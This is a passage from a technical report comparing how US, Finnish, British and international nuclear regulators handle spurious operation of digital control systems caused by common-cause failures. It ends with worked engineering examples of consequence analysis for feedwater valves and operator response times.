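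Some risk assessment models also omit the parts of a digital system or some of the links between plant systems. An applicant may use a substitute event in place of a detailed digital model, but its effects on the modeled equipment and operator actions must be at least as bad as those of the real failure. The analyst therefore still needs much the same list of unwanted actions as for a bounding argument.

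### The acceptance criteria in section B.3.3

Section B.3.3 has one criterion for spurious operation and two for common-cause failures that happen during another event. The criteria refer to the final safety analysis report, which records a plant's design basis and accident analyses, and to the licence amendment request, in which an owner asks the NRC to approve a change.

- **Spurious operation.** If the applicant has not fully mitigated a postulated spurious operation or eliminated it from further consideration, its consequences must be bounded by the acceptance criteria in the final safety analysis report or the licence amendment request.
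- **Anticipated operational occurrence with a common-cause failure.** For each such occurrence in the design basis, the calculated plant response must not release more than 10 percent of the applicable dose guideline values, or cause the primary coolant pressure boundary to lose its integrity. The calculation may use realistic or conservative assumptions.
- **Postulated accident with a common-cause failure.** For each such accident in the design basis, combined with each single postulated common-cause failure, the response must not exceed the full dose guideline values or violate the integrity of either the primary coolant pressure boundary or the containment. Realistic or conservative assumptions are again acceptable.

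The dose and barrier limits therefore do not apply directly to spurious operation. The effects of an unwanted action must instead stay within the limits in the plant's own documents, which may cover fuel condition and cooling-circuit pressure as well as dose.

The criterion for spurious operation does not specify which of those limits applies. Safety reports usually set stricter limits for anticipated operational occurrences than for postulated accidents. If a defect opens three relief valves at once, the result could be unacceptable under the limits for the opening of one valve, which a plant may treat as an operational occurrence, but well within the limits for a large pipe break. The introduction to section B.3.3 refers to the limiting events applicable to the proposed system, which narrows the choice but does not settle it.

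In his comments on Revision 8, Scarola suggested that spurious operation from a random hardware failure should meet the limits for operational occurrences, with conservative analysis, and that spurious operation from a design defect should meet the limits for postulated accidents, with best-estimate analysis. The staff agreed that the two causes were different and clarified the guidance on each, but did not add his limits to the criterion. An applicant who wants to use the accident limits for spurious operation would be wise to get the staff's agreement before doing the calculation.

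The applicant may also include new acceptance criteria in the licence amendment request. This is sensible if a new system creates an event that the old safety report did not cover. It also means the applicant supplies the limit as well as the analysis that has to meet it, so the staff need to review both.

Scarola also objected to the tenfold difference between the two dose limits. In his view, a common-cause failure combined with either kind of event is already beyond the design basis, so the two combinations differ negligibly in safety significance. He added that best-estimate studies usually check whether the core stays coolable and the barriers hold, and that accurate dose calculations would need much more modelling. The staff replied that operational occurrences happen during a plant's life while postulated accidents are not expected to, and that the limits dated from 1997 and had drawn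 no complaints about the burden.

The staff's reasoning about frequency is sound. A defect that disables protection on one demand in 1,000 would coincide with a once-in-ten-years disturbance about once in 10,000 years, and with a once-in-10,000-years accident about once in 10 million years. A stricter limit for the more frequent combination makes sense even though both are rare. Scarola's point about the cost of dose calculations is stronger, and the absence of earlier complaints does not really answer it.

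### The dispute over non-safety equipment

Mark Burzynski of the firm SunPort made the most detailed legal objection to the draft of Revision 8. He wrote that the draft's treatment of spurious operation in non-safety equipment "lacks a clear, integrated, and coherent regulatory basis". His argument concerned equipment, such as a turbine or feedwater controller, that has no direct connection to a safety system.

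The draft relied partly on IEEE 603, the standard for safety systems. Burzynski accepted that it applies when a non-safety controller can directly operate safety equipment. But its clause on other systems covers connected equipment, nearby equipment, and a single random failure that both causes an event and weakens the protection against it. None of these describes a software defect that moves several unconnected feedwater valves. He also asked what the basis would be for plants licensed to the older IEEE 279.

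Burzynski found no better basis in the Commissioners' 1993 memorandum. Its first three points concerned accidents already in the safety report and diverse ways of responding to them, not new events started by several spurious operations. He says the NRC already knew about non-safety distributed control systems then, but the Commissioners left them out of their directions to staff.

Burzynski also pointed to conflicts with other NRC guidance. Standard Review Plan section 7.7, on control systems, and DI&C-ISG-04, interim guidance on digital communications, both seemed to require that spurious operations meet the limits for operational occurrences. In reviews of new plants, however, the staff had treated some of these failures as beyond-design-basis events with different limits. Engineers also had a developed method and a known list of events for analysing failure to act, but had neither for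 analysing spurious operation of several components.

The staff agreed with his general comment that the draft had not stated its regulatory basis clearly, and said that they had clarified it. They disagreed with his detailed arguments, maintaining that spurious operation is a possible outcome of a common-cause failure and that the Commissioners' 1993 direction covers common-cause failures from latent defects together with their effects. They declined to address section 7.7 and the interim guidance because those documents were outside the scope of the revision.

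This explains why the staff may consider spurious operation under the Commissioners' policy, but it does not identify a regulation that requires the owner of an unconnected turbine controller to analyse a software defect in it. Burzynski's legal point therefore still seems right to me, at least for that equipment. The staff's position is easier to defend on engineering grounds, because leaving out turbine and feedwater control would ignore much of the equipment that has gone wrong.

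Burzynski also wanted to address them. He proposed segmentation, which he called the most direct approach, and cited Watts Bar Unit 2 in Tennessee as a precedent. He argued that separate control groups are unlikely to encounter the same trigger at the same time because they follow different signals, whereas redundant safety divisions all measure the same quantities. He added that operators watch the control groups continuously.

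Scarola thought the draft of 7-19 was too narrow in another way, because it concentrated on software and gave reviewers no criteria for a random hardware failure in a shared processor or network. He argued that such a failure is significantly more likely than a design defect to upset several functions. The draft referred reviewers to Regulatory Guide 1.53, but Scarola said that guide did not cover a single hardware failure that affects several plant functions.

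The NRC staff agreed that such hardware failures can affect several functions, but said that other guidance covered them. They kept 7-19 limited to latent design defects, changed its title to match, and added a footnote placing spurious operation from single failures in the design basis. The documents they recommended for control systems included section 7.7, which Burzynski had called confusing and they had declined to revise. These changes separated the two causes more clearly but did not improve the guidance for hardware failures, the more likely cause.

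Scarola also changed the result on another point. The draft had directed applicants to consider an event created by spurious operation of a single safety function, such as both trains of emergency core cooling. He replied that a defect in a reusable piece of software would affect every function that used it, in one processor or several. The staff agreed and added a warning to 7-19 that a failure in a shared software block can affect all of those functions. An applicant can therefore no longer assume that the unwanted actions are limited to one function.

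### Industry objections to Revision 9

The NEI was the only commenter on the draft of Revision 9. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* shows that the NEI wanted 7-19 to cover only important safety systems, such as those that trip the reactor or start emergency equipment. The staff refused because the Commissioners' 2023 policy refers to digital instrumentation and control systems in general, and because neither the staff's proposal nor the Commissioners' reply had called for removing non-safety systems from the guidance.

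The NEI also asked that reviewers consider only vulnerabilities that might lead to loss of a safety function. This limit would have removed much of spurious operation from the review. The staff answered that loss of function may be the only concern for some designs but not for all.

The NEI's third request concerned partial actuation, in which only some divisions act. It wanted 7-19 to follow NUREG/CR-6303, a 1994 report on analysing reactor protection systems, which tells analysts to assume that identical blocks in all divisions fail together. With four divisions, that assumption leaves one case of unwanted action to analyse, instead of the 15 that arise if any combination can act. The staff kept partial actuation, saying that the older report's assumptions suited the designs of its time and might not suit future ones. This seems right for defects that depend on timing, though it leaves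 analysts with more cases and less of a standard method.

The NEI objected to assuming that a common-cause failure is certain, because combining this with other pessimistic assumptions, such as those common in fire risk studies, could distort the result. It asked to use justified best-estimate probabilities instead. The staff replied that there was still too little experience to be confident in any such value, but that reviewers could accept a conservative probability below 1 with a technical justification. The gaps in the operating record support the staff's position, although the NEI is right that several worst-case assumptions together can make one risk look larger than another for no physical reason.

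The habit in protection engineering of treating actuation as safe can easily obscure spurious operation. In one exchange with the staff, the NEI suggested that a failed power supply might put a system in its safe state, which it described as "actuated", with no adverse effect on safety. For a relief valve, however, the actuated state may not be the safe one. The staff agreed to focus on harmful failures, but their revised wording covers adverse plant conditions as well as failure to perform a safety function.

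### The position in late 2026

Two proposed rules could change the binding requirements that underlie 7-19. One, which the NRC proposed in December 2025, would adopt the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, with comments due by 17 February 2026, according to PRIA's *NRC Seeks to Incorporate Latest IEEE Safety Standards for Nukes* (2025). Unlike 7-19, a standard adopted by regulation is binding. But IEEE 603 covers safety systems, so adopting the new edition would not necessarily resolve Burzynski's question about unconnected non-safety controllers.

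In July 2026 the NRC proposed a much broader revision of its licensing rules. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a package of 17 measures, including wider use of risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements. The package would amend Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which contains the General Design Criteria. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the Commissioners to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

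A third proposal, from Scarola, may matter sooner for digital upgrades. NRC staff use 7-19 to review applications, but the regulation 10 CFR 50.59 lets owners make some plant changes without prior NRC approval if they meet its conditions. Scarola asked the staff to recommend the technical advice in 7-19 for those changes too. They refused, calling it irrelevant to how owners carry out the regulation.

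Owners making such changes have instead used Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22 and its supplement. The NRC uses issue summaries to clarify its positions and endorse industry guidance, among other purposes. Summary 2002-22 endorses a 2001 industry report on digital upgrades. The supplement, which the NRC announced in *Clarification on Endorsement of Nuclear Energy Institute Guidance in Designing Digital Upgrades* (2018), describes the qualitative assessment that owners can use to argue that a failure is sufficiently unlikely.

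The NRC scheduled a draft revision of both documents for publication on 20 November 2026, as Federal Register document 2026-23629. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) summarises the notice. The draft would remove wording that owners had read as barring them from using 10 CFR 50.59 to modify or replace the reactor protection system and the system that starts emergency equipment. The NRC said the wording "gave a mistaken impression" of such a restriction. The draft would also clarify that the qualitative assessment is meant to address software common-cause failure.

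The NRC says this corrects a misreading and does not relax the regulation, but the practical effect could still be large. Under 7-19, reviewers accept a qualitative assessment only for systems of lower importance and expect a detailed study for reactor protection. If an owner can replace a protection system under 10 CFR 50.59, NRC staff would not apply the criteria of section B.3.3 to it before installation. How often this happens will depend on the final wording and on how many replacements qualify under 10 CFR 50.59. The notice allows 30 days for comments, after which the staff will decide whether to issue the revision.

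## How other countries treat spurious operation

American owners may use realistic assumptions to analyse a spurious operation caused by shared software, because the NRC places it beyond the design basis. Finland and Britain make no such general concession for control systems. Finnish rules limit how severe a controller's failure may be according to the controller's safety class, whatever caused the failure. British inspectors start from a pessimistic assumption about how often a computer-based controller fails, and the owner has to justify assuming a lower rate. Regulators from these and other countries have agreed a common position on spurious operation, but it leaves most acceptance limits to each country.

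### The multinational common position

Regulators reviewing new reactor designs worked together in the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP). They approved a working group on digital systems in March 2008, according to MDEP's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Working Group (DICWG)*. MDEP's *Technical Report on the Relational Structure* (2016) lists 13 regulators and support organisations, including those of the United States, Britain, Finland, France, China and Russia. All members supported MDEP's *Common Position on Spurious Actuation* (2017), which is not legally binding.

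Under the common position, engineers treat every plausible spurious actuation as an initiating event. An actuation is plausible if it is "not eliminated by justified and documented technical means". Engineers therefore can't exclude one just because they consider it unlikely. They need a documented technical reason, such as independence between the controllers that would all have to fail. An actuation that requires only one system to fail may well be plausible, particularly if that system was also supposed to prevent it.

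The evaluation covers all safety classes, so it includes the unconnected turbine and feedwater controllers that Burzynski argued the American rules did not cover. It also includes digital devices inside pumps, valves and breakers, and the systems that supply power and cooling. MDEP gives the example of a ventilation fan that loses its lubrication and stops. The control electronics then lose their cooling and equipment may operate spuriously, which an engineer who looked only at the controller's software would miss.

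An engineer may use one spurious actuation to bound others if its consequences are at least as bad as theirs. Any spurious actuations that the design has not removed must meet each country's own acceptance criteria. MDEP members also agreed that no spurious actuation of a single control system should be able to cause a severe accident, meaning one that is worse than a design-basis accident and significantly damages the core. This limit applies regardless of frequency, whereas the NRC's risk-informed route could in principle allow such an actuation if it added little enough to the core damage frequency.

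Spurious actions can combine in too many ways to analyze each one. If five valves can each open in any minute of an hour, there are 60⁵ possible sequences, about 780 million, without counting partial opening or reclosing. MDEP members accept that safety analyses may not cover unwanted actions spread out in time, or an unwanted action that happens at a different time from an independent event. Designers should instead avoid these combinations or use technical means to make them acceptably unlikely. This awkwardly brings likelihood back into the argument for some of the hardest cases. Physical reasoning can still cover many of the sequences if opening all five valves at once is clearly worse than any other pattern, including chattering like that seen at Pickering.

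The common position leaves open whether the analysis should be conservative or realistic, which may be why regulators with quite different rules could all support it. It also assumes that control systems of different safety classes are sufficiently independent and diverse. A software platform or maintenance tool shared between classes could undermine that assumption.

The 2017 text was to remain valid until MDEP updated or archived it. The working group's products are now in an archive, according to NEA's *Working Group on Digital Instrumentation and Control (WGDIC)*. Ismael Garcia, an NRC engineer, leads a task group that has been drafting a broader international position on common-cause failure. In *Nuclear Energy Agency's Consensus Position on the Common Cause Failure*, he still directs analysts to the 2017 text for spurious actuation.

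Garcia's draft framework requires an assessment to show that common-cause failure is reasonably prevented or mitigated, or is not risk significant. This closely follows the 2023 American policy, so the next international position may allow more use of risk estimates. Garcia also points out that the remedy can be outside the control system. A reactor whose physical design tolerates an unwanted valve opening may need less protection against software that commands one.

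### Finland's limits by safety class

The Finnish regulator, STUK, sets binding design requirements in Guide YVL B.1, *Safety Design of a Nuclear Power Plant* (June 2019). An owner can propose an alternative but must show convincingly that it achieves the required level of safety. This edition applies to new plants until further notice. STUK decides separately how to apply it to plants that were already operating or under construction.

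Designers have to consider random failures and systematic ones, such as software errors, and any malfunctions that result. They must analyse all possible failure modes, and may have to follow a function across several systems. STUK limits the allowed consequences according to the class of the failed equipment. Class 3 is the lowest of three numbered safety classes, and class EYT equipment falls outside them.

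| Class of failed control equipment | Failure starts the event | Failure during an anticipated operational occurrence | Failure during an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EYT | No worse than an anticipated operational occurrence | No essential worsening of the plant's state | No essential worsening |
| Class 3 | No worse than a class 1 postulated accident | No worse than a class 1 postulated accident | No essential worsening |

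Finnish law defines these events by frequency. An anticipated operational occurrence can be expected at least once in 100 operating years. A class 1 postulated accident can be expected less than once in 100 years but at least once in 1,000, and a class 2 accident is rarer still. The limits therefore seem to use safety class in place of the failure rate, which nobody can measure. Designers give less assurance for equipment in the lower class, so its worst failure has to be milder.

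This substitution can go wrong. Allowing a class 3 controller to cause a class 1 accident makes sense if the controller fails in this way less than once in 100 years. But if a software defect made it do so every 20 years, the plant would face accident consequences at the frequency of an operational occurrence.

Suppose a class EYT controller runs both feedwater valves and a program defect opens them together. In Finland, the result must be no worse than an operational occurrence, the same limit that applies when a faulty circuit board opens them. The Finnish approach therefore avoids the American question of whether the program defect is unlikely enough to justify a more lenient analysis.

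STUK also requires designers to consider a control failure during another event. For example, if the plant loses its outside power and the feedwater controller then opens both valves, the outcome must still meet the limits for the original event. This combination is relevant to defects that only a disturbance would trigger, but American guidance does not require it for spurious operation.

Under a separate rule, no single anticipated failure or spurious action of an active component during normal operation may lead to a situation that requires the systems designed for postulated accidents. The rule is meant to exclude sequences like the one at Pickering, where one stuck relief valve led to emergency core cooling.

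The class limits stop at class 3. For class 2 safety functions, designers postulate a common-cause failure during an operational occurrence or a class 1 accident, and they must include spurious actuations that could affect the safety function. STUK calls this combination a design extension condition. It has its own acceptance limits, and the plant must withstand it without severe fuel failure. This is the nearest Finnish equivalent to the American beyond-design-basis category, but it does not directly cover a defect that makes a class 2 system start equipment during normal operation. For that case, designers can rely on a general requirement that common-cause failures have only minor effects on plant safety, which is much less precise than the class 3 limits.

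### British limits on reliability claims

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) relies more on frequency. Its inspectors judge a safety case partly by how often a fault is expected and how likely the protection is to fail when it occurs. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) explains how inspectors should treat computers in both estimates.

For a computer-based control system, ONR requires a robust justification, specific to that system, for any claim below 3 × 10⁻¹ failures per year, or about one failure every three years. Without one, an inspector has little reason to accept that spurious operation by the controller is a remote possibility, and it would be frequent enough to count as an anticipated operational occurrence.

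ONR also limits the reliability an owner can claim for the protection system. It considers 10⁻⁴ failures per demand the best figure anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. Suppose a controller opens a valve spuriously 0.3 times a year, and one computer-based system protects against the consequences. With the best permitted claim, the valve would open spuriously and the protection would fail about 3 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, or once in 33,000 years. An owner who needed a lower frequency could justify a better controller or add another protection system. If the second system failed once in 100 demands, independently of the first, the frequency would fall to 3 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

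If an owner needs diverse systems for the most important safety functions and one is computer-based, ONR expects one of the others to be non-computer-based. Replacing the processor with a programmable logic chip does not meet this expectation, because ONR treats chips configured with a hardware description language like software.

ONR caps the combined claim for several control systems at about a factor of ten, because the systems may share a software fault. Without this cap, owners could try to avoid the limits above by combining several weaker claims. For example, three systems, each credited with a 0.3 probability of failing to stop a fault, would appear to reduce the fault's frequency by a factor of 37. If an owner needs a larger reduction than the cap allows, inspectors consider whether to assess the systems as safety systems.

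The limit of 10⁻⁴ applies only to failure on demand, not to how often a protection system acts without a demand. An owner could therefore justify a very low probability of failure on demand for a system that still operates spuriously often enough to cause trouble. The owner also needs either a separate frequency for spurious operation or a demonstration that its consequences are acceptable.

ONR issued the current edition in December 2023, without technical changes, and scheduled its next major review for December 2026. ONR's companion guide on control systems, *Safety Related Systems and Instrumentation* (2023), is due for review in May 2028.

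### The IAEA and IEC texts

The design requirements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (SSR-2/1, 2016), apply the single failure criterion to each safety group, the set of equipment that responds to a particular event. The group must work despite one failure of its own. IAEA guidance adds that it should also work despite spurious actions that cause the event or result from it. This tests whether protection survives the unwanted action, but does not limit how severe the action may be. The IAEA recognises that older plants may be unable to meet every requirement, and expects their owners to compare them with current standards, for example during periodic safety reviews.

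The IAEA's more detailed guide, SSG-39, *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), gives segmentation as an example of a design feature that can make a spurious actuation unlikely enough to exclude. The MDEP members took the idea of plausibility from this passage and applied it more generally.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers common-cause failure in its standard 62340, *Nuclear power plants* (2007). Designers must avoid such failures in systems with category A functions, the most important for safety, and provide independent control systems to overcome those that still occur. Like other forms of diversity, an independent system helps less once the main system has opened a valve, unless the independent system can close it. The standard also leaves out most feedwater and turbine control because it focuses on category A.

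Pakonen (2021) warns that adding many levels of defence can increase the risk of spurious actuation, because complex architectures are harder to design and verify. Finland requires a back-up protection system in case of common-cause failure of the main one, and the same warning applies to that back-up.

### What each choice costs

The American approach can avoid extra hardware, because a plant that fails a conservative calculation may pass a realistic one. But engineers may still need separate calculations for a hardware failure and for a software defect that moves the same valves, and they have to agree with the NRC staff on which limit applies.

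Most of the effort in applying the common position goes into drawing up and maintaining the list. Engineers have to trace ventilation, power supplies and embedded devices, then revisit the evaluation when any of these change. MDEP members want this work to start during design, when dividing functions among controllers is still relatively easy.

Finnish owners can expect to spend more on hardware. If a controller's worst failure exceeds the limit for its class, they may have to divide the controller, add a device that restricts its commands, or build it to the standards of a higher class. They also need the back-up protection system. Combining controller failures with other events adds analysis, since 20 controllers and 30 events would give 600 pairs before any screening.

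In Britain, a claim of higher reliability mainly requires more evidence. A team independent of the suppliers has to check the finished software, and ONR strongly recommends statistical testing. A protection system that is not computer-based would add its own cabinets, spare parts and maintenance.

The Finnish limits seem the most useful model for control systems. They apply to the equipment that fails most often in the American event reports, and they are no less strict when the cause is software. They would need a clearer limit on spurious operation by the protection system to cover the whole problem.

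| Body | What engineers postulate | Assumptions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Spurious operation from a shared design defect | Realistic or conservative; no other event | Criteria in the plant's safety report or licence request |
| MDEP | Every plausible spurious actuation, in all safety classes | Left to each country | National criteria; no severe accident from one system |
| STUK | All control system failure modes, alone and during other events | Same class limit for hardware and software causes | Event class set by the equipment's safety class |
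| ONR | Control system failure at a justified frequency | About 0.3 failures a year unless the owner justifies less | Claim for one computer-based safety system no better than 10⁻⁴ per demand |
| IAEA | Spurious actions that cause or follow an event, plus a single failure | Single failure criterion | Safety group still performs its function |
| IEC | Common-cause failure in systems with category A functions | Failure possible despite measures to avoid it | Independent systems able to overcome it |

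## Analysing the consequences step by step

Whichever country's limit applies, analysts have to work out what the plant would do if its controllers sent the wrong commands. They start by listing the controllers' outputs and end by calculating a pressure, water level or fuel condition to compare with the limit. The early steps need the most care because the argument depends on the list being complete.

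### Listing what each controller can reach

For each processor, the engineer lists every pump, valve, breaker and control rod drive that its outputs can operate. A pump belongs on the list if the processor can start it, even if its program is not meant to. The engineer then does the same for everything the processors share, such as networks, power supplies and workstation screens. This includes shared measurements, because a false pressure reading can make several working controllers act wrongly.

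Tracing these links is harder in a digital plant. NRC's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems* notes that a reviewer can see the wires and pipes connecting analogue equipment, while digital connections, such as dependencies through data, timing and shared resources, are less obvious. For example, two controllers with no cable between them may still rely on the same time signal. The engineer therefore needs the plant drawings, the network configuration and a list of the signals that controllers exchange. Structured hazard-analysis methods, which also provide input to risk models, can help trace these links.

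The next step is to group the outputs that one defect could drive together. All the outputs of one processor belong in the same group. Outputs of two processors also belong together if both processors run the same program on similar inputs or use the same signal, unless a documented feature of the design prevents a defect from affecting both. Two controllers that run different programs on the same platform are harder to classify. A defect in the platform's operating software could affect both, but it may need a trigger that occurs in only one.

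The analyst then lists the wrong states each output could take: on, off, fully open, shut, frozen, drifting or cycling. The actuator rules some of these out. If a motor takes 30 seconds to open a valve, a software error cannot open it in one second, though an error can still open it at an unusual moment or keep reversing it.

### From wrong commands to plant conditions

The engineer first works out how each wrong state affects reactivity, heat removal, coolant inventory (the amount of water in the reactor's cooling circuit) and pressure, because a list of valve positions cannot be compared directly with a limit on pressure or fuel condition. The table shows the usual first effects in a pressurised water reactor, where high-pressure water carries heat from the core to steam generators and boils a separate supply of feedwater there.

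| Unwanted action | Reactivity | Heat removal | Coolant inventory | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control rods withdraw | Rises | Little change | Little change | Rises |
| Feedwater valves open | Rises as the coolant cools | Rises | Little change, but the water shrinks | Falls |
| Feedwater valves shut | Falls as the coolant warms | Falls | Little change, but the water expands | Rises |
| Relief valve on the cooling circuit opens | Little change | Little change | Falls | Falls |
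| Make-up pumps start | Depends on the boron in the added water | Little change | Rises | Rises |
| Coolant pumps stop | Falls as the coolant warms | Falls | Little change | Rises |

The engineer then looks for an event in the plant's safety report that has the same effects. The existing analysis bounds the unwanted action if the analysed event disturbs the plant at least as far and as fast, from a starting state at least as bad, and the analysis relies only on protection that would still work. If any of these conditions is not met, the engineer has to calculate a new transient.

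Suppose a controller shuts every feedwater valve. The safety report probably already covers the loss of all feedwater pumps, which also stops the flow, so a new calculation may be unnecessary. But a pump that loses power keeps delivering some water for a few seconds as it slows down. If the valves can stop the flow faster than that, the old analysis is slightly too optimistic, and the engineer has to check whether the difference matters.

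### Protection that does not share the cause

The calculation can include a reactor trip, an isolation valve or an operator's action only if the defect that caused the spurious operation cannot also disable it. In a May 2020 draft of 7-19, NRC staff described four layers of defence: the control systems, the reactor trip, the equipment that limits an accident, and the displays and manual controls that operators use. When a control system operates spuriously, the first layer has already failed, so the engineer has to check whether the same defect could disable any of the other three.

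For example, KEPCO & KHNP's *Control System CCF Analysis* (2014) lists several signals that stop the control rods from withdrawing in the APR1400, a large Korean pressurised water reactor. One comes from two other control systems, which regulate reactor power and the flow of steam past the turbine, and it blocks only automatic withdrawal. Another comes from the protection system and blocks manual withdrawal as well. A defect in the shared control platform that withdrew the rods might also disable the first signal, so an engineer would have better grounds for crediting the second.

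KEPCO & KHNP's *CCF Coping Analysis*, a companion study on failure to act, assumes that the defect in the digital safety systems is present before each initiating event. The same assumption is sensible for spurious operation when a protective function runs on the affected platform, because testing alone cannot show that the function would still work despite the defect.

Under BTP 7-19, NRC reviewers divide this work. A reactor engineer evaluates the calculated plant response, and an instrumentation specialist judges whether a diverse system is independent enough. The division makes sense, but the two reviewers have to share their findings. Otherwise, the reactor engineer may conclude that the plant stays within its limits because an isolation valve closes after 80 seconds, without knowing that the faulty controller sends the closing signal.

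### Counting the combinations

The number of cases grows quickly if one defect can affect a lot of equipment. For example, 20 actuators that can each be normal, fully open or fully closed have 3²⁰ combinations, of which 3,486,784,400 contain at least one fault. At ten minutes per simulation, one computer would need about 66,000 years to run them.

Now suppose the 20 actuators are in five independent groups of four, and only one group can fail at a time. Each group has 3⁴ − 1 = 80 faulty combinations, so there are 400 in total. The same computer could run them in less than three days.

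The reduction depends on the groups being independent. If one defect could reach any two of the five groups, the analysis would have to cover another 64,000 combinations, because there are ten pairs of groups and each pair has 80 × 80 ways for both to be faulty. Working through them would take more than a year. The count also assumes that everything moves at once. If each wrong command could arrive at any of ten moments, the 400 cases for single groups would become 972,400.

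Symmetry can reduce the count further. If the four actuators in a group are identical feedwater valves on identical steam generators, it may matter only how many are open and how many are shut. There are then 14 distinct faulty cases instead of 80.

### Letting one case stand for many

Engineers usually avoid running even 400 cases by showing that one of them is worse than the rest. Suppose each of four valves can take any position from shut to fully open, and harm is measured by one quantity, such as peak reactor power. If opening any valve further never reduces the harm, whatever the positions of the others, then the harm is greatest when all four are fully open. This is because opening the valves fully one at a time, starting from any other combination, would never reduce the harm. A single calculation therefore covers every combination, including those with partly open valves.

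Each limit needs its own worst case, because opening feedwater valves cools the reactor too much, while shutting them cools it too little. If harm rises steadily in one direction for each limit, the 80 combinations in a group reduce to two, and the 400 in the illustration reduce to ten.

Assuming that every valve is in its most alarming position at once can miss the worst case. If the feedwater valves shut, pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rises, but a relief valve opening at the same time lowers it. An engineer looking for the highest pressure should therefore assume the relief valve stays shut, and one looking for the greatest loss of coolant should assume it opens.

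A weaker condition can also help, namely that H is a convex function of the valve positions. Harm may then fall at first as the valves open, but it rises ever more steeply after that. The worst case still has every valve either fully open or fully closed, but not necessarily all of them open, so for four valves the engineer has to check 16 combinations.

The engineer has to justify these conditions from the physics of the plant. A few calculations at intermediate positions are a useful check, but they cannot prove that no position between them is worse.

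### Where the apparent worst case is not the worst

A moderate fault can be worse than a large one if the large one trips the reactor sooner. Suppose a reactor at 100% power has one trip that acts within a second when power rises by at least 2% per second, and another that acts when power reaches 115%. An unwanted rod withdrawal that raises power by 5% per second sets off the first trip, and power peaks at about 105%. A withdrawal that raises power by 1.9% per second does not, so power climbs for nearly eight seconds and reaches 115%. An engineer who analysed only the fastest withdrawal would underestimate the peak.

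Oscillation can also have a larger effect than holding a valve at either end position. For example, holding a valve open might eventually raise the pressure by 1 bar in a circuit where pressure swings die away slowly (a damping ratio of 0.1). If the valve opens suddenly and stays open, the pressure peaks at about 1.7 bar above normal before settling. If it instead swings smoothly between shut and open at the circuit's natural frequency, the pressure eventually peaks at about 3 bar above normal. Repeated movement can also damage pipes, as it did at Pickering, and a calculation of peak pressure would not show this damage.

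Timing can also change the worst case, as with the emergency pumps that start into a cold, full vessel. If feedwater valves open just after a reactor trip, the consequences can be worse than if they open at full power.

Working controllers in other groups can also worsen the event. When too much feedwater cools the reactor, an automatic rod controller may detect the low coolant temperature and withdraw the rods to raise it. The controller is working as designed, but it adds reactivity when the cooler water is already adding some. Independence between groups therefore reduces the number of faults to consider but does not remove the physical connections between the groups. The calculation has to include the response of the groups that have not failed, and the engineer may need to run it with the rod controller in automatic and again in manual.

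### Four feedwater valves on one controller

A worked example shows how an existing analysis can stop being enough. The figures are illustrative but roughly realistic for a large pressurised water reactor producing 3,400 megawatts of heat.

The plant has four steam generators, each of which normally receives 500 kg of feedwater per second through its own valve. A fully open valve passes 750 kg per second, and the pumps can deliver 2,500 kg per second in total. When a generator contains 20 tonnes more water than normal, a high-level signal from the protection system closes an isolation valve and stops feedwater to that generator. At 40 tonnes above normal, water would enter the steam pipes, which are not built to carry it.

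The safety report covers one valve opening fully. The owner then replaces four separate controllers with one that drives all the valves. A defect in the new controller could open any number of valves.

| | One valve opens | Two valves open | Four valves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra water to each affected generator | 250 kg/s | 250 kg/s | 125 kg/s |
| Extra water in total | 250 kg/s | 500 kg/s | 500 kg/s |
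| Extra heat removal | 73 MW | 147 MW | 147 MW |
| Time to isolation | 80 s | 80 s | 160 s |
| Extra water by then | 20 tonnes | 40 tonnes | 80 tonnes |
| Time until water enters the steam pipes if isolation fails | 160 s | 160 s | 320 s |

Warming the added water from 220 °C to 280 °C removes about 293 kilojoules of extra heat per kilogram. This extra heat removal equals about 2% of reactor power with one valve open and about 4% with four open. The cooler water returning to the core adds reactivity, so reactor power rises until it matches the extra heat removal. The old analysis therefore no longer bounds the power rise or the amount of water added.

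Opening four valves adds only twice as much water per second as opening one, because the pumps have reached their limit. Each generator therefore fills half as fast, and filling continues for twice as long before isolation, so the total water added is four times as large.

The worst case depends on which consequence is considered. Opening four valves adds the most water before isolation, but opening two cools the reactor just as strongly and fills the affected generators twice as fast. The third and fourth valves take water away from the first two, so a generator does not fill steadily faster with each additional open command. An engineer who assumed that a shared defect always opens every valve, much as the NEI proposed for identical blocks in protection divisions, would miss the case that leaves the least time to respond.

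The new calculation has to include several effects that the simple heat balance leaves out. The feedwater arrives colder when its total flow rises, because the heaters have more water to warm with about the same steam. The pumps may trip if they run beyond their normal range. Once the isolation valves close on all four generators, none of them has normal feedwater, whereas three still did in the old analysis. Cooling then goes from excessive to insufficient unless the emergency feedwater pumps start. If two valves open while the other two shut, the engineer also has to consider uneven cooling across the core.

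Starting conditions matter even more. If all four valves open just after a reactor trip, when the steam generators are producing little steam, nearly all of the 2,500 kg per second is surplus. The extra heat removal rises from 147 to about 730 megawatts, and isolation comes after about 32 seconds. If the cooling circuit holds 250 tonnes of water, its temperature could fall by up to about 14 °C before then, after allowing for the heat the core still gives off. The engineer has to show that the inserted rods keep the reactor shut down in the colder water. Finnish rules would cover this combination, but American guidance on spurious operation would not require engineers to analyse it.

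### The operators' response time

In the example so far, a separate protection system closes the isolation valves. If the feedwater controller sent the closing signal itself, the engineer could not credit isolation, and the operators would have to stop the pumps before the plant reached its limit. In that time, something would have to alert them to the problem, and they would have to work out what it was and act.

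Suppose an alarm sounds when a generator contains 10 tonnes more water than normal, and the operators then need three minutes to find the cause and stop the pumps. With one or two valves open, the alarm sounds after 40 seconds and the pumps stop after 220, which is too late because water enters the steam pipes after 160. The operators have more time in the larger failure, when four valves are open. The alarm then sounds after 80 seconds and the pumps stop after 260, a minute before water would enter the steam pipes.

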